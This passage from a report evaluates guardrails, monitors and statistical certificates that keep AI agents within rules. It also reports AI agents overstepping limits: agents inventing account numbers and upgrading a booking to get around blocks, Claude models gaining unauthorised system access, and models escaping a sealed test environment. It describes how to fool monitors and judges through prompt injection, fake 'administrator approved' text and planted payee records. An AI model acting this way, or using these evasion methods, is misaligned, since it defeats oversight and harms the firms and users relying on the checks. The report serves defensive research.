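Because both systems block any call that breaks a rule, a score below 100% would mostly indicate a programming error. The score does not measure whether the rules were the right ones.

The same applies to Agent-C's result against hostile users. In 17 shop tasks and 17 airline tasks, a simulated user tried to make the agent do something forbidden, such as sending a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of the shop tasks without a safeguard and in none with Agent-C. However, Kamath and colleagues counted a run as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy, so an agent that never breaks the policy scores zero by definition, whatever else it does.

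The columns on completed tasks are more informative, because the proof does not imply that an agent will finish its work. Agent-C raised the completion rate in nearly every comparison. With Qwen3-32B, it took 44% longer per ordinary task than an unrestricted agent using the same model.

### Soteria and what a verified plan adds

A gate that checks one call at a time may let an agent reach a state where every remaining action would break a rule. Soteria tries to prevent this by having the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". An automatic verifier then checks that every call in the plan meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules.

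In one example, the airline's policy lets an agent cancel a reservation only after it has checked that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The first plan left out this check, so the verifier rejected it before any tool ran, and the model had to repair the plan. With a library of ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, the verifier approved 65 of 68 plans within eight attempts, and 38 of 60 without it.

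The guarantee still comes from the gate, because the agent can depart from its plan. Without the gate, agents with verified plans and sub-plans kept all the rules in 80% of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 58% with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the gate raised both figures to 100%. The plan mainly helps the agent find another way to proceed after the gate blocks it.

Soteria gives a blocked agent the reason for the block and the remaining steps of its plan. This help may explain why Soteria avoids much of what Dantas and colleagues call the "verifier tax", meaning the drawbacks of enforcement. They took the term from the customer-service experiment in which agents invented account numbers to get around blocks. Soteria's rules can prevent such inventions by requiring that a value come from an earlier lookup.

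The improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The main results come from one attempt per task. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts at each plan instead of eight, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks within the rules and AgentSpec, an earlier rule checker, completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. With Opus, Soteria also cost about 2.5 times as much per airline task as an unguarded agent. On Toolathlon it cost less than half as much, but it completed 18.6% of tasks, compared with 30.2% for the unguarded agent, counting tasks in which it broke rules.

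### How far ahead the guarantees reach

Dantas and colleagues conclude that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. A run-time checker can't examine actions the agent has not yet generated. Fifteen of the 38 studies in the review check plans before execution, and most of those need a finite workflow specified in advance.

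A payment cap can hold for any number of steps without contradicting this, because it is a narrow rule that the gate can maintain one transfer at a time. The cap doesn't ensure that the task as a whole ends well. Without breaking it, the assistant could use up the day's limit for a supplier on invoices that aren't due until next month, and then be unable to pay the one that is due today.

Agent-C has a similar limit. It checks that there is still a way to continue the run within the rules, not that the agent will find one. If a rule says that the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because a closing call could still follow. If the agent then tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C can only end the run with an error, and the proof of compliance for whole runs does not cover runs that end this way.

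Soteria extends the guarantee to every path of a verified plan, an advance on the work that Dantas and colleagues could review, as their search ended in May 2026. But if the verifier can't approve a plan within the allowed attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. It also checks "eventually" rules at the end of the task, when it may be too late to prevent a violation.

### The rules have to be complete and correct

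A proof that a gate enforces a rule applies to the rule as written. For each benchmark, He and colleagues spent a few hours turning policies into formal rules. A language model wrote the first draft and a person checked every clause, but they still found incorrect and missing rules in an audit, which they corrected. A run can therefore score as fully compliant and still break the policy the rules were meant to express.

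An example from He and colleagues suggests that their cancellation rule may have a gap. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their published rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows as business class, so an agent could apparently satisfy it by upgrading the booking, looking it up again and confirming that no flight had departed.

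Translation from ordinary language introduces further errors. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues got better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's rules for the shop from the policy document. The agent scored 100% for conformance and 42.1% for completed tasks, both with those rules and with rules written by people.

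The two findings are compatible. A PDDL translation has to describe a whole planning problem, while Agent-C's rules only restrict individual calls, and Kamath and colleagues tried just one policy. Equal scores also don't prove that two sets of rules mean the same thing, because the rules can differ on cases that no test task contains. A firm should have someone who knows the policy write down cases it should block and cases it should allow, then run the formal rules on both.

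Some systems weight their rules instead of enforcing them strictly, because the rules may contain errors. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, had GPT-4o extract rules from policy documents and express them in temporal logic. ShieldAgent then learns a weight for each rule and combines the weighted rules into a probability. This reduces false alarms from bad rules, but it no longer guarantees that every rule is enforced. Although ShieldAgent uses logical formulas and the paper describes its policies as verifiable, it detected 90.1% of the rule violations in the tests.

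### The gate needs truthful data

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the record of an agent's actions lacks the facts a rule refers to. In October 2026 they replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from chains of seemingly harmless tool calls. They did not run any agents, so the study measures detection, not prevention. The five main rules were general and required earlier approval for risky actions, covering deletions, disabled protections, payments, data sent outside, and changes to devices or settings.

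The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Three independent programs, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so the checking software did not cause the errors. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment, legitimate or not. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

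A more specific rule did better by flagging only transfers to payees that had never appeared in earlier account data, which the records do contain. In the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44% under the general payment rule to 24%, though detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Kekatos and colleagues then attacked that rule. They added one line to each flagged record that presented the attacker's account as an ordinary directory entry. The monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. The logic worked as designed on false data, and the attack did not have to deceive a language model.

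The repaired rule accepts a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made. With this change, the same attack never succeeded, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the database behind the lookup could still get through. The original and repaired rules gave identical results on clean data, so a test without an attacker could not have revealed the difference between them.

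Soteria's proofs similarly assume that each tool behaves as its description says. If a result contradicts the description, Soteria stops the run, but by then the tool has already acted. In its strict mode, Soteria treats a network time-out as a failed call and lets the agent try again. If the call was a bank transfer, trying again risks a double payment.

### There must be no way around the gate

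A gate controls only the actions that pass through it, and in the AmPermBench test many file edits bypassed auto mode's classifier. A proof about the payment cap would fail for the same reason if the assistant could also run commands and read the bank password from a file, because it could then make transfers without calling the payment tool. The gate should therefore be the only component with the password, so that the bank refuses requests from anywhere else.

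Other programs can also change the facts between the check and the action. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process modifies the data their rules refer to. A similar assumption fails when a firm runs two copies of the assistant with separate gates. Each gate keeps its own total, so together the copies can send a supplier twice the daily cap. One shared total fixes this if each gate checks and updates it in a single step.

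Engineers can test or enforce most of these conditions. For example, they can list every account that can move money and remove the assistant's access to all but one. One exception is the condition that the rules are complete, because a proof can't reveal a hazard nobody wrote a rule about.

### The programme for broad guarantees

Enforcing a payment cap is much narrower than guaranteeing that an AI system does no serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for extending mathematical guarantees towards this broader guarantee. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

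The payment gate is a small example of this programme. Its world model is a table of daily totals, its specification is the cap, and the proof takes two sentences. Ray also places current rule-based safeguards for agents within the programme. The aim is to provide the same three components for far more capable systems in far more complicated settings, with a bound on the probability of harm where certainty isn't possible.

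The reason to attempt a proof is that it covers every case in its scope and doesn't rely on observing how the model behaves. Within the limits of its assumptions, it therefore avoids the problems that testing has with rare harms, attackers who adapt, and models that can tell they are being tested.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two components. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most feared threats involve systems too complex to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a reliable model of its effects on the human body. Even with such a model, measuring the world precisely enough to apply it would often be impractical.

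Specifying harm is a separate difficulty, because many harms depend on what words mean. Kekatos and colleagues found some evidence of this when they applied their five rules to R-Judge's labelled records of agents at work. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved things like leaked private information or bad advice, which leave no distinctive pattern in the sequence of tool calls, so better rules about tool calls would not have caught many of them.

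Supporters of the programme have two good replies. First, a world model need not be complete or exact. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to represent uncertainty explicitly, so that a proof can cover a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction. Engineers similarly design a bridge for any load up to a limit without predicting the traffic. Second, a specification need not define harm in general. It can forbid particular outcomes, such as opening a valve above a certain pressure.

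Both replies work best where people already understand the system well. A model that allows for a wide range of possibilities is less likely to exclude the true one, but it can make almost every useful action impossible to prove safe. A list of forbidden outcomes makes the specification manageable, but it does not cover harms that nobody thought to list. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether developers can confine powerful AI systems to settings with good models. That is plausible for a system that controls a chemical plant through a few valves, but much less so for an assistant that writes to people, because its effects depend on how they respond.

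Progress since 2024 has mostly come in settings where the world model is easy to write. Soteria's model consists of descriptions of an airline's or a shop's tools. Language models have also made both the rules and the plans easier to produce. These results weaken the objection that formal methods need too much expert labour for everyday use. They do little to answer Dickson, because Soteria's proofs don't represent what happens to a passenger after the agent cancels a flight. Dantas and colleagues also found no approach that combined sound proofs, full coverage, scale, rules with the intended meaning, and a useful agent.

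A buyer can reasonably demand a proof wherever a short rule can describe a serious and irreversible harm. A vendor that can't guarantee a payment cap has little excuse, because the gate needs only a few lines of code and control over the bank password. But demanding a proof that the assistant's emails never mislead anyone would in practice mean forbidding it to write emails.

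## Statistical certificates: what they promise and when they fail

A firm can prove a limit on how often the email assistant's judge misses personal data, but not that it never does. The usual method is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) set out in *Conformal Risk Control*. It works with any judge that scores each proposed action, however inaccurate the judge is.

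### Choosing a threshold from known violations

Suppose the judge scores every proposed email from 0 to 100 for the risk that it sends personal data to an unapproved recipient. The gate blocks any email that scores at or above a threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false blocks. Ray applies conformal risk control to this choice in four steps:

1. Collect n emails that break the rule, of the kind the assistant might propose in use.
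2. Have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a miss budget b, such as 5%, and round (n + 1) × b down to a whole number k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If k is zero, block every email.

With 99 known violations and a 5% budget, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The next violation that the assistant proposes brings the total to 100. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it is among the five lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

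The bound holds for any judge accuracy and any distribution of scores, with 99 examples as well as with a million. Because the firm calibrates only on violations, the bound also doesn't depend on how often the assistant attempts one. However, the known violations must be exchangeable with future ones, so 99 English emails would give no bound for the Warsaw office.

The general method can limit any bounded loss that never rises as the gate becomes stricter, such as misses. The share of blocked emails that were harmless doesn't qualify, because it can go up or down as the threshold moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the basic method can fail by almost any amount for losses like this.

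A buyer should also check which type of error the vendor has limited. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, sets its thresholds on safe runs. That can limit false alarms but not misses.

### What the bound averages over

The 5% limit is an average over all violations. If 4% of violations are in Polish and the judge scores them all at zero, the gate can miss every one of them and still stay within the limit.

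The 5% miss rate is also an average over calibration draws. A firm that happened to collect a different 99 violations would get a different threshold and a different true miss rate. If no two scores are equal, the true rate exceeds 5% in about 44% of draws, and in one draw in 20 it exceeds 9%. Lower rates in other draws keep the average at 5%, but the firm will use only one threshold.

It may therefore prefer to be 95% confident that the miss rate of its own gate is at most 5%. With the same 99 violations, this stronger guarantee requires setting the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, which means more false blocks. A vendor that reports a "certified 5% miss rate" should state which of the two guarantees it has.

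### Dividing a budget over an episode

An episode is one task from start to finish. Suppose the assistant makes up to H = 20 proposals per episode, and the firm will accept a chance of d = 5% that any violation gets through. A designer can split such a budget across steps even if they depend on each other, so Ray divides it equally and calibrates the gate to miss each proposed violation with probability at most

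d/H = 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25%.

The smaller budget requires at least 399 known violations, because (n + 1) × 0.0025 must reach 1, where n is the number of known violations. A 5% budget for a single action requires only 19. Under the smaller budget, the gate has to block everything if there are fewer than 399 known violations. With exactly 399, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so the gate has to catch every one.

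Even with more data, the gate would still block harmless actions. Ray simulated a judge that scores a random violation above a random harmless action about 96% of the time. With a 5% budget over 20 steps, violations occurred in 4.9% of episodes, as intended. But the simulated score distributions imply that, with a 5% budget, the gate would block about 20% of harmless actions when the budget covers a single action, and about 62% when it covers 20 steps.

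The equal split is pessimistic because it allows for a violation at every step. If the assistant attempts no more than two violations per episode on average, a budget of 2.5% for each is enough, and the firm needs only 39 examples. But a firm seldom knows the average number of attempts in advance, and an attacker can raise it.

Ray's other solution is to calibrate on whole episodes. Each episode counts as one example, scored by its least suspicious violation. The firm then doesn't have to divide the budget by H, and 19 episodes are enough to avoid automatically blocking everything. But whole episodes have to be exchangeable with future ones, a stronger assumption than exchangeability of single violations.

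### Meeting the budget by blocking everything

A gate can meet any miss budget by blocking every action. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. In each of 500 random splits, Ray used half of the instructions to set the threshold and the other half to test it. At a 5% budget, every judge's threshold blocked everything.

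We can infer little about the judges from this result because each half contained only 17 or 18 violations, just short of the 19 that the method requires. At a 10% budget, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%.

More examples would fix the shortage of data but wouldn't help a judge that can't tell violations from harmless actions. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, Ray calibrated several sizes of Qwen2.5 to a 10% budget. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did hardly better than guessing and blocked every harmless call. The 3-billion-parameter model blocked 58% of the harmless calls, and the 7-billion-parameter model blocked 3%. All three stayed within the budget.

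For a single decision, Ray proves that the information available to the gate sets the lowest false-block rate it can achieve at a given miss rate, whatever threshold is chosen. In one experiment, Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one call and from untrusted tool output in the other. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108, so no threshold could separate the calls in those pairs.

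Useful certificates are possible, though. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that answer only "block" or "allow". These judges have no threshold to adjust, so the researchers varied the prompt. They had a model write candidate prompts, tested each one on attacks set aside for testing, and kept a prompt only if its miss rate was below the allowed limit with 90% confidence.

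Checking many prompts requires a stricter test of each, as with the cells of a coverage table. For a single prompt, catching 22 of 22 attacks is enough to put the upper limit on its miss rate below 10%. For the best of 20 prompts, the equivalent is 51 of 51 under the simple correction that Jawad and colleagues use for a fixed set of candidates.

The more advanced method uses test results to guide the next rewrite, but limits how much those results reveal so that the guarantee still holds. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and a 10% budget, it found a prompt that missed 1% of new attacks and passed 78% of harmless items on BIPIA, a set of hidden prompt injections. On Deepset, a set of direct attacks, the figures were 4% and 94%. The simpler method, with 20 prompts fixed in advance, could not certify any of them on either set, so it returned no prompt. A buyer would notice that sooner than a gate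 that blocks everything.

### An attacker who changes what the judge reads

The firm calibrates on violations that nobody has disguised. An attacker can add text that makes a violation look harmless to the judge without changing the action itself. Let η be the largest increase in the miss probability that the attacker can cause at any threshold, within a stated limit such as 16 added tokens. Ray proves that the chance of an unsafe episode is then at most

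d + H × η.

With d = 5% and H = 20, an attacker who raises the miss probability by one percentage point raises this limit to 25%. An increase of 4.75 points raises the limit to 100%.

Real increases in the miss rate can be much larger. Ray took all 35 AgentDojo violations, appended to each a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action, and compared 11 judges at a fixed threshold. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges, including Gemma-2-9B, whose rate went from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and the measured miss rates of the two Claude models among them fell. On these estimates, the formula gives no useful limit for any of the eight.

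A second judge may not help much. On 34 attack goals that a judge had flagged before any rewriting, a single rewrite brought the scores of two judges below the threshold in 41% of cases.

If the firm knows η, it can calibrate to a stricter budget of d/H − η per step and recover the original 5% limit. In this example, that requires η to be below 0.25 percentage points for every permitted rewrite at every threshold. Testing rewrites can show that η is large, but not that it is small. Ray lists finding a practical way to verify such a limit as an open problem. Until one exists, the firm can do more by keeping the attacker's text away from the judge, as Claude Code's March classifier did by not reading tool results.

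Jawad and colleagues' certificates don't cover attackers who adapt either, but a test on one kind of attack was encouraging. They let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each BIPIA attack against GPT-4o-mini. The prompt certified at 10% let through at most 7% of the attacks, while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser let through about 80%.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A blocked agent usually tries something else. To measure the effect of this, Ray ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, with an attacker's instructions hidden in the material it read. The gates that blocked its actions used fixed thresholds, not certified ones.

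| Gate's judge | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented most attacks by blocking more than three-quarters of all calls. In the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the judge did not improve safety there. It blocked 85% of calls in those episodes, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the other 389 episodes, the share of successful attacks fell from 11.6% to 1.0%.

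The fall from 45 to 30 with the larger judge could be due to chance, even though that judge was better at separating violations from harmless calls in the 60-call test. Ray also tried Gemma-2-9B at three thresholds on the banking and Slack tasks and found no significant reduction in attacks.

In a separate rerun of the 389 episodes, Ray compared each episode with and without the gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate to blocked agents taking a different route. Some may be due to random variation, because the number of successful attacks without the gate also differed between the two runs (45 and 38).

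The firm can't work out this effect from recordings made without a gate. Two assistants could behave identically until something blocks them, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Their recordings without a gate would be the same, and so would their judge scores, so the firm would have to run its assistant with the gate in place to tell which one it has.

The gate may also need a memory of its earlier decisions. Ray worked out the best possible gates for an invented two-step task in which a blocked agent tries again. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal scored high and 2% of the time if it scored low. At a 5% risk budget, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number,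 and 1.14 for the best gate with a single fixed threshold.

The certificate can still hold when there is feedback, because dividing by H allows for steps that depend on each other. But it fails if blocked agents produce violations unlike the ones in the calibration set. For example, an assistant might respond to a block by putting the personal data in an attachment that the judge scores lower. The firm could recalibrate on violations collected with the gate running, but the new threshold might change the agent's behaviour again.

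### Certificates for agents whose behaviour changes

Several groups have worked on this circularity. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) deals with thresholds that change the data they are later applied to. In control engineering, a threshold calibrated under one controller isn't directly valid for the next, so *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a margin based on how far the two controllers' behaviour can differ.

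The work closest to AI agents is *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a safe policy, a way of choosing actions whose risk the firm already knows to be acceptable, and works out how far a new policy may depart from it. The firm can estimate the new policy's risk from records of the safe policy, counting a recorded action four times if the new policy would take it four times as often.

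The method caps this ratio. A low cap keeps the agent close to its old behaviour, while a high cap lets it follow the new policy almost freely. The method tries caps from low to high and stops before the estimated risk, plus a margin for the limited data, exceeds the budget. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk then stays within the budget for a finite sample, even for losses that can rise as well as fall. This result fills a gap left by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

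Their tests covered medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules, but not agents that call tools. The method assumes that the environment stays the same. It also needs the probability that each policy assigns to each action, and a firm that rents a model may not be able to get those probabilities. Jawad and colleagues point out that Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't supply token probabilities and that they are also unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models.

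The bound is still an average over calibration draws. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that holds with high probability for the policy actually selected, but it is exact only in the limit as the number of rounds grows. A firm can therefore have an average bound that holds for the data it has, or a stronger bound that takes effect at an unspecified amount of data.

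### "Almost surely safe" according to a cost model

A different kind of guarantee applies to the text a model generates. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, which steers a model's answer as the model writes it. In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability one.

The method relies on a trained cost model, which assigns a harm cost of zero or more to each part of an answer. An answer counts as safe if its total cost stays within a budget. InferenceGuard tracks the remaining budget, and in the theory any answer that uses it up receives an infinite penalty. Even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty makes the expected penalty infinite, so if the best way of generating answers has a finite expected penalty, it has zero probability of exceeding the budget.

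The theorem therefore applies to a perfectly optimised generator and defines safety by the cost model's scores. If the cost model assigns no cost to an answer that reveals an address, that answer counts as safe under the theorem. The working system also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one and searches a limited number of candidate continuations, so it may not find a safe answer even when one exists.

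On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard set for testing harmful answers, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had such training. Despite the theorem, about 9% of Alpaca's answers therefore failed by the cost model's own standard. InferenceGuard did better than other steering methods, but a rate of 100% on one set of prompts is the same kind of evidence as any other test without failures. Ji and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee extends to jailbreaks.

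### Guarantees against small changes to the input

Some certificates do cover attackers, provided the attacker can change the input only in a defined way. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the best-known method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Attackers can make an image classifier give a wrong label by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

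A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower limit, above one half, on the chance that a noisy copy receives the winning label. The label can't change as long as the alteration is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

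On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the method certified correct labels for 49% of images against changes of up to 0.5, while the same classifier labelled 67% correctly without an attacker. For changes of up to 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius can't be made larger without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger change some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different label. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or replaces it with another.

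Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced a comparable method for text, called erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It defends against attackers who append a string of tokens to a harmful request so that a filter fails to flag it. The method erases tokens from the end one at a time, up to a set limit, such as 20, and runs the filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the method treats the request as harmful.

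When the attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is the original request. A filter that catches the original therefore catches the disguised version too, whatever the added tokens are. Kumar and colleagues can calculate the certified detection rate without running any attacks, because it equals the filter's detection rate on undisguised requests. That rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. With up to 20 erasures, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts, respectively.

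The number of checks grows quickly as the method covers more kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker may have added up to 20 of an input's 100 tokens. The method needs 21 checks if the added tokens come at the end, roughly 1,800 if they form one block anywhere in the text, and more than 10²⁰ if they can be scattered. Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless request by mistake.

The certificate also covers only attempts to make a harmful request look harmless. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would bother to make their own harmless request look harmful. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a stranger who writes to an email assistant might do this to stop it from working.

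Researchers have since extended these ideas, but the guarantees still hold only while the attacker's changes stay within a set limit. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that read images and write text. It also studies how to certify with fewer samples, because the standard method needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies decisions about harmful prompts within a radius measured in token edits.

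Token edits are a poor description of most attacks on the email assistant. The attacker writes the whole email, so there is no clean original to which they have added 20 tokens. A request reworded from scratch is also outside the certified range, even if its meaning stays the same.

*SMSR* (2026) uses a unit that suits agents better, the stored note. It protects an agent that saves notes from past conversations and retrieves them later. Its certificate covers an attacker who controls a limited number of the notes the agent might retrieve and can fill them with any text. But an assistant that stores a note after every email gives a stranger control of another note with each message, so the certificate is useful only if the firm also limits messages from strangers.

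## Deciding what may be claimed and for how long

The firm that runs the email assistant may have a proof about its payment cap, a test result for its judge and perhaps a statistical certificate. Each covers a different part of the assistant and depends on different assumptions. A safety case combines them into one argument about a stated use.

### A short safety case for the assistant

A safety case has five parts. The claim is a statement of which harm will not happen, or how often it may. The evidence consists of proofs, tests and records, and the argument is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim. The assumptions are conditions the argument needs but doesn't establish. The known doubts are reasons to think the claim could still be wrong.

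A narrow claim is easier to defend. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, for example, argues that the company's models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. It does not cover threats in which people's harmful intentions are central, or milder faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

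Suppose the firm plans a three-month trial in its British office, with about 100 tasks a day and 6,000 in all. It sets some limits outside the assistant's control. The assistant pays from a separate account that has no overdraft and never holds more than £5,000. It can open only one customer's record per task. The mail server lets it send at most 20 emails a day to unapproved addresses, and a member of staff reads those emails every evening and can switch the assistant off.

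The firm's main claim is that wrong payments will cost at most £5,000 before someone has to top up the account, and that misaddressed emails will expose at most 20 customers' data a day. Three smaller claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Known doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than £1,000 a day | Proof about the gate, and a check that the assistant has no other way to move money | Only the gate has the bank password, and its clock is right | A fraudster may use several accounts |
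| Personal data reaches an unapproved recipient in at most 0.6% of tasks, with 95% confidence | 520 independent trials without a leak | Requests resemble those in the trials, and nobody attacks | The tests included few long tasks |
| If the gate and the judge both fail, losses stay within £5,000 per top-up and 20 customers a day | Bank and mail-server settings, and a drill in which staff tried to exceed both limits | The assistant can't change the settings | An old email thread may contain other customers' data |

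The argument rests mostly on the limits on damage. Even a fraudster with several accounts can take no more than the £5,000 in the account. The judge's test result allows for as many as 34 leaks in 6,000 tasks and doesn't apply if someone attacks the assistant, but the daily limit on emails applies either way. If 34 leaks would be too many, the firm can have a person approve each email to an unapproved address, which is quicker than improving the judge.

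Several layers of protection help only if no single fault can disable them all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Another organisation ran the test environment and had mistakenly left internet access open, although the models' instructions said they had no access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to check that configuration before every test, state the limits in every prompt and run a monitor that can stop the test.

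### What a vendor should report about a guardrail

A buyer needs enough detail to check a vendor's safety case. Ray proposes a minimum reporting standard for run-time guardrails, with four parts:

1. The language in which the firm writes its rules, the questions that a judge or other outside source answers, and the data that the gate trusts. For the assistant, the trusted data includes the clock, the payment totals and the approved list.
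2. The miss rate and false-block rate that the vendor is aiming for, and not only an overall measure of accuracy.
3. Whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it, with runs of the same tasks with and without the gate to show how its behaviour changes.
4. For any statistical certificate, the cases used for calibration, the reason to think future cases are exchangeable with them, and how much an attacker could raise the miss rate.

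The second item matters because a gate can have a respectable overall score and still be useless. The Gemma-2-9B judge that blocked 78% of harmless items in Ray's tests had an AUC of 0.813. Instead of relying on an overall score, a buyer should set a target such as missing at most 5% of violations while blocking at most 10% of harmless actions.

The firm has to add the software version and an expiry date to these four items, because a change in the assistant or its surroundings can make a good result irrelevant.

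### Events that void earlier evidence

A change rarely affects every part of a safety case. The firm can decide in advance what each kind of change would require:

| Event | Payment cap | Judge's test result | Limits on damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Still holds | Repeat the test, because the agent may propose different emails | Check that the new model can't get around them |
| New tool | Check that the tool can't move money | Doesn't cover tasks that use the tool | Check that the tool can't send email or open more records |
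| Changed rule | Prove the new rule | Retest if the definition of personal data has changed | Still hold |
| New users | Still holds | Doesn't cover their requests | Still hold if the evening reader knows their language |
| Known attack | Still holds unless the attack alters the gate's data | Doesn't apply; test the attack and variants of it | Still hold unless the attack reaches the bank or mail settings |

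A new base model may be able to get past even limits that don't depend on its judgment. Anthropic mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. A limit that held against last year's model may therefore need to be tested again.

OpenAI had to reconsider its own evidence in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary signs that the forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and many stayed paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. The firm could do the same on a small scale by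 switching off email after a leak while payments continue.

Regular reviews catch changes that nobody noticed at the time. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update the framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and that it reviews it at least every 12 months. Twelve months is a long time between reviews for an assistant whose work changes from week to week.

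The mix of requests can also change gradually, without any single event. The firm could count requests by task type every week and retest when a type's share doubles or a new type appears.

With these conditions, the firm can give its staff a statement that they can use:

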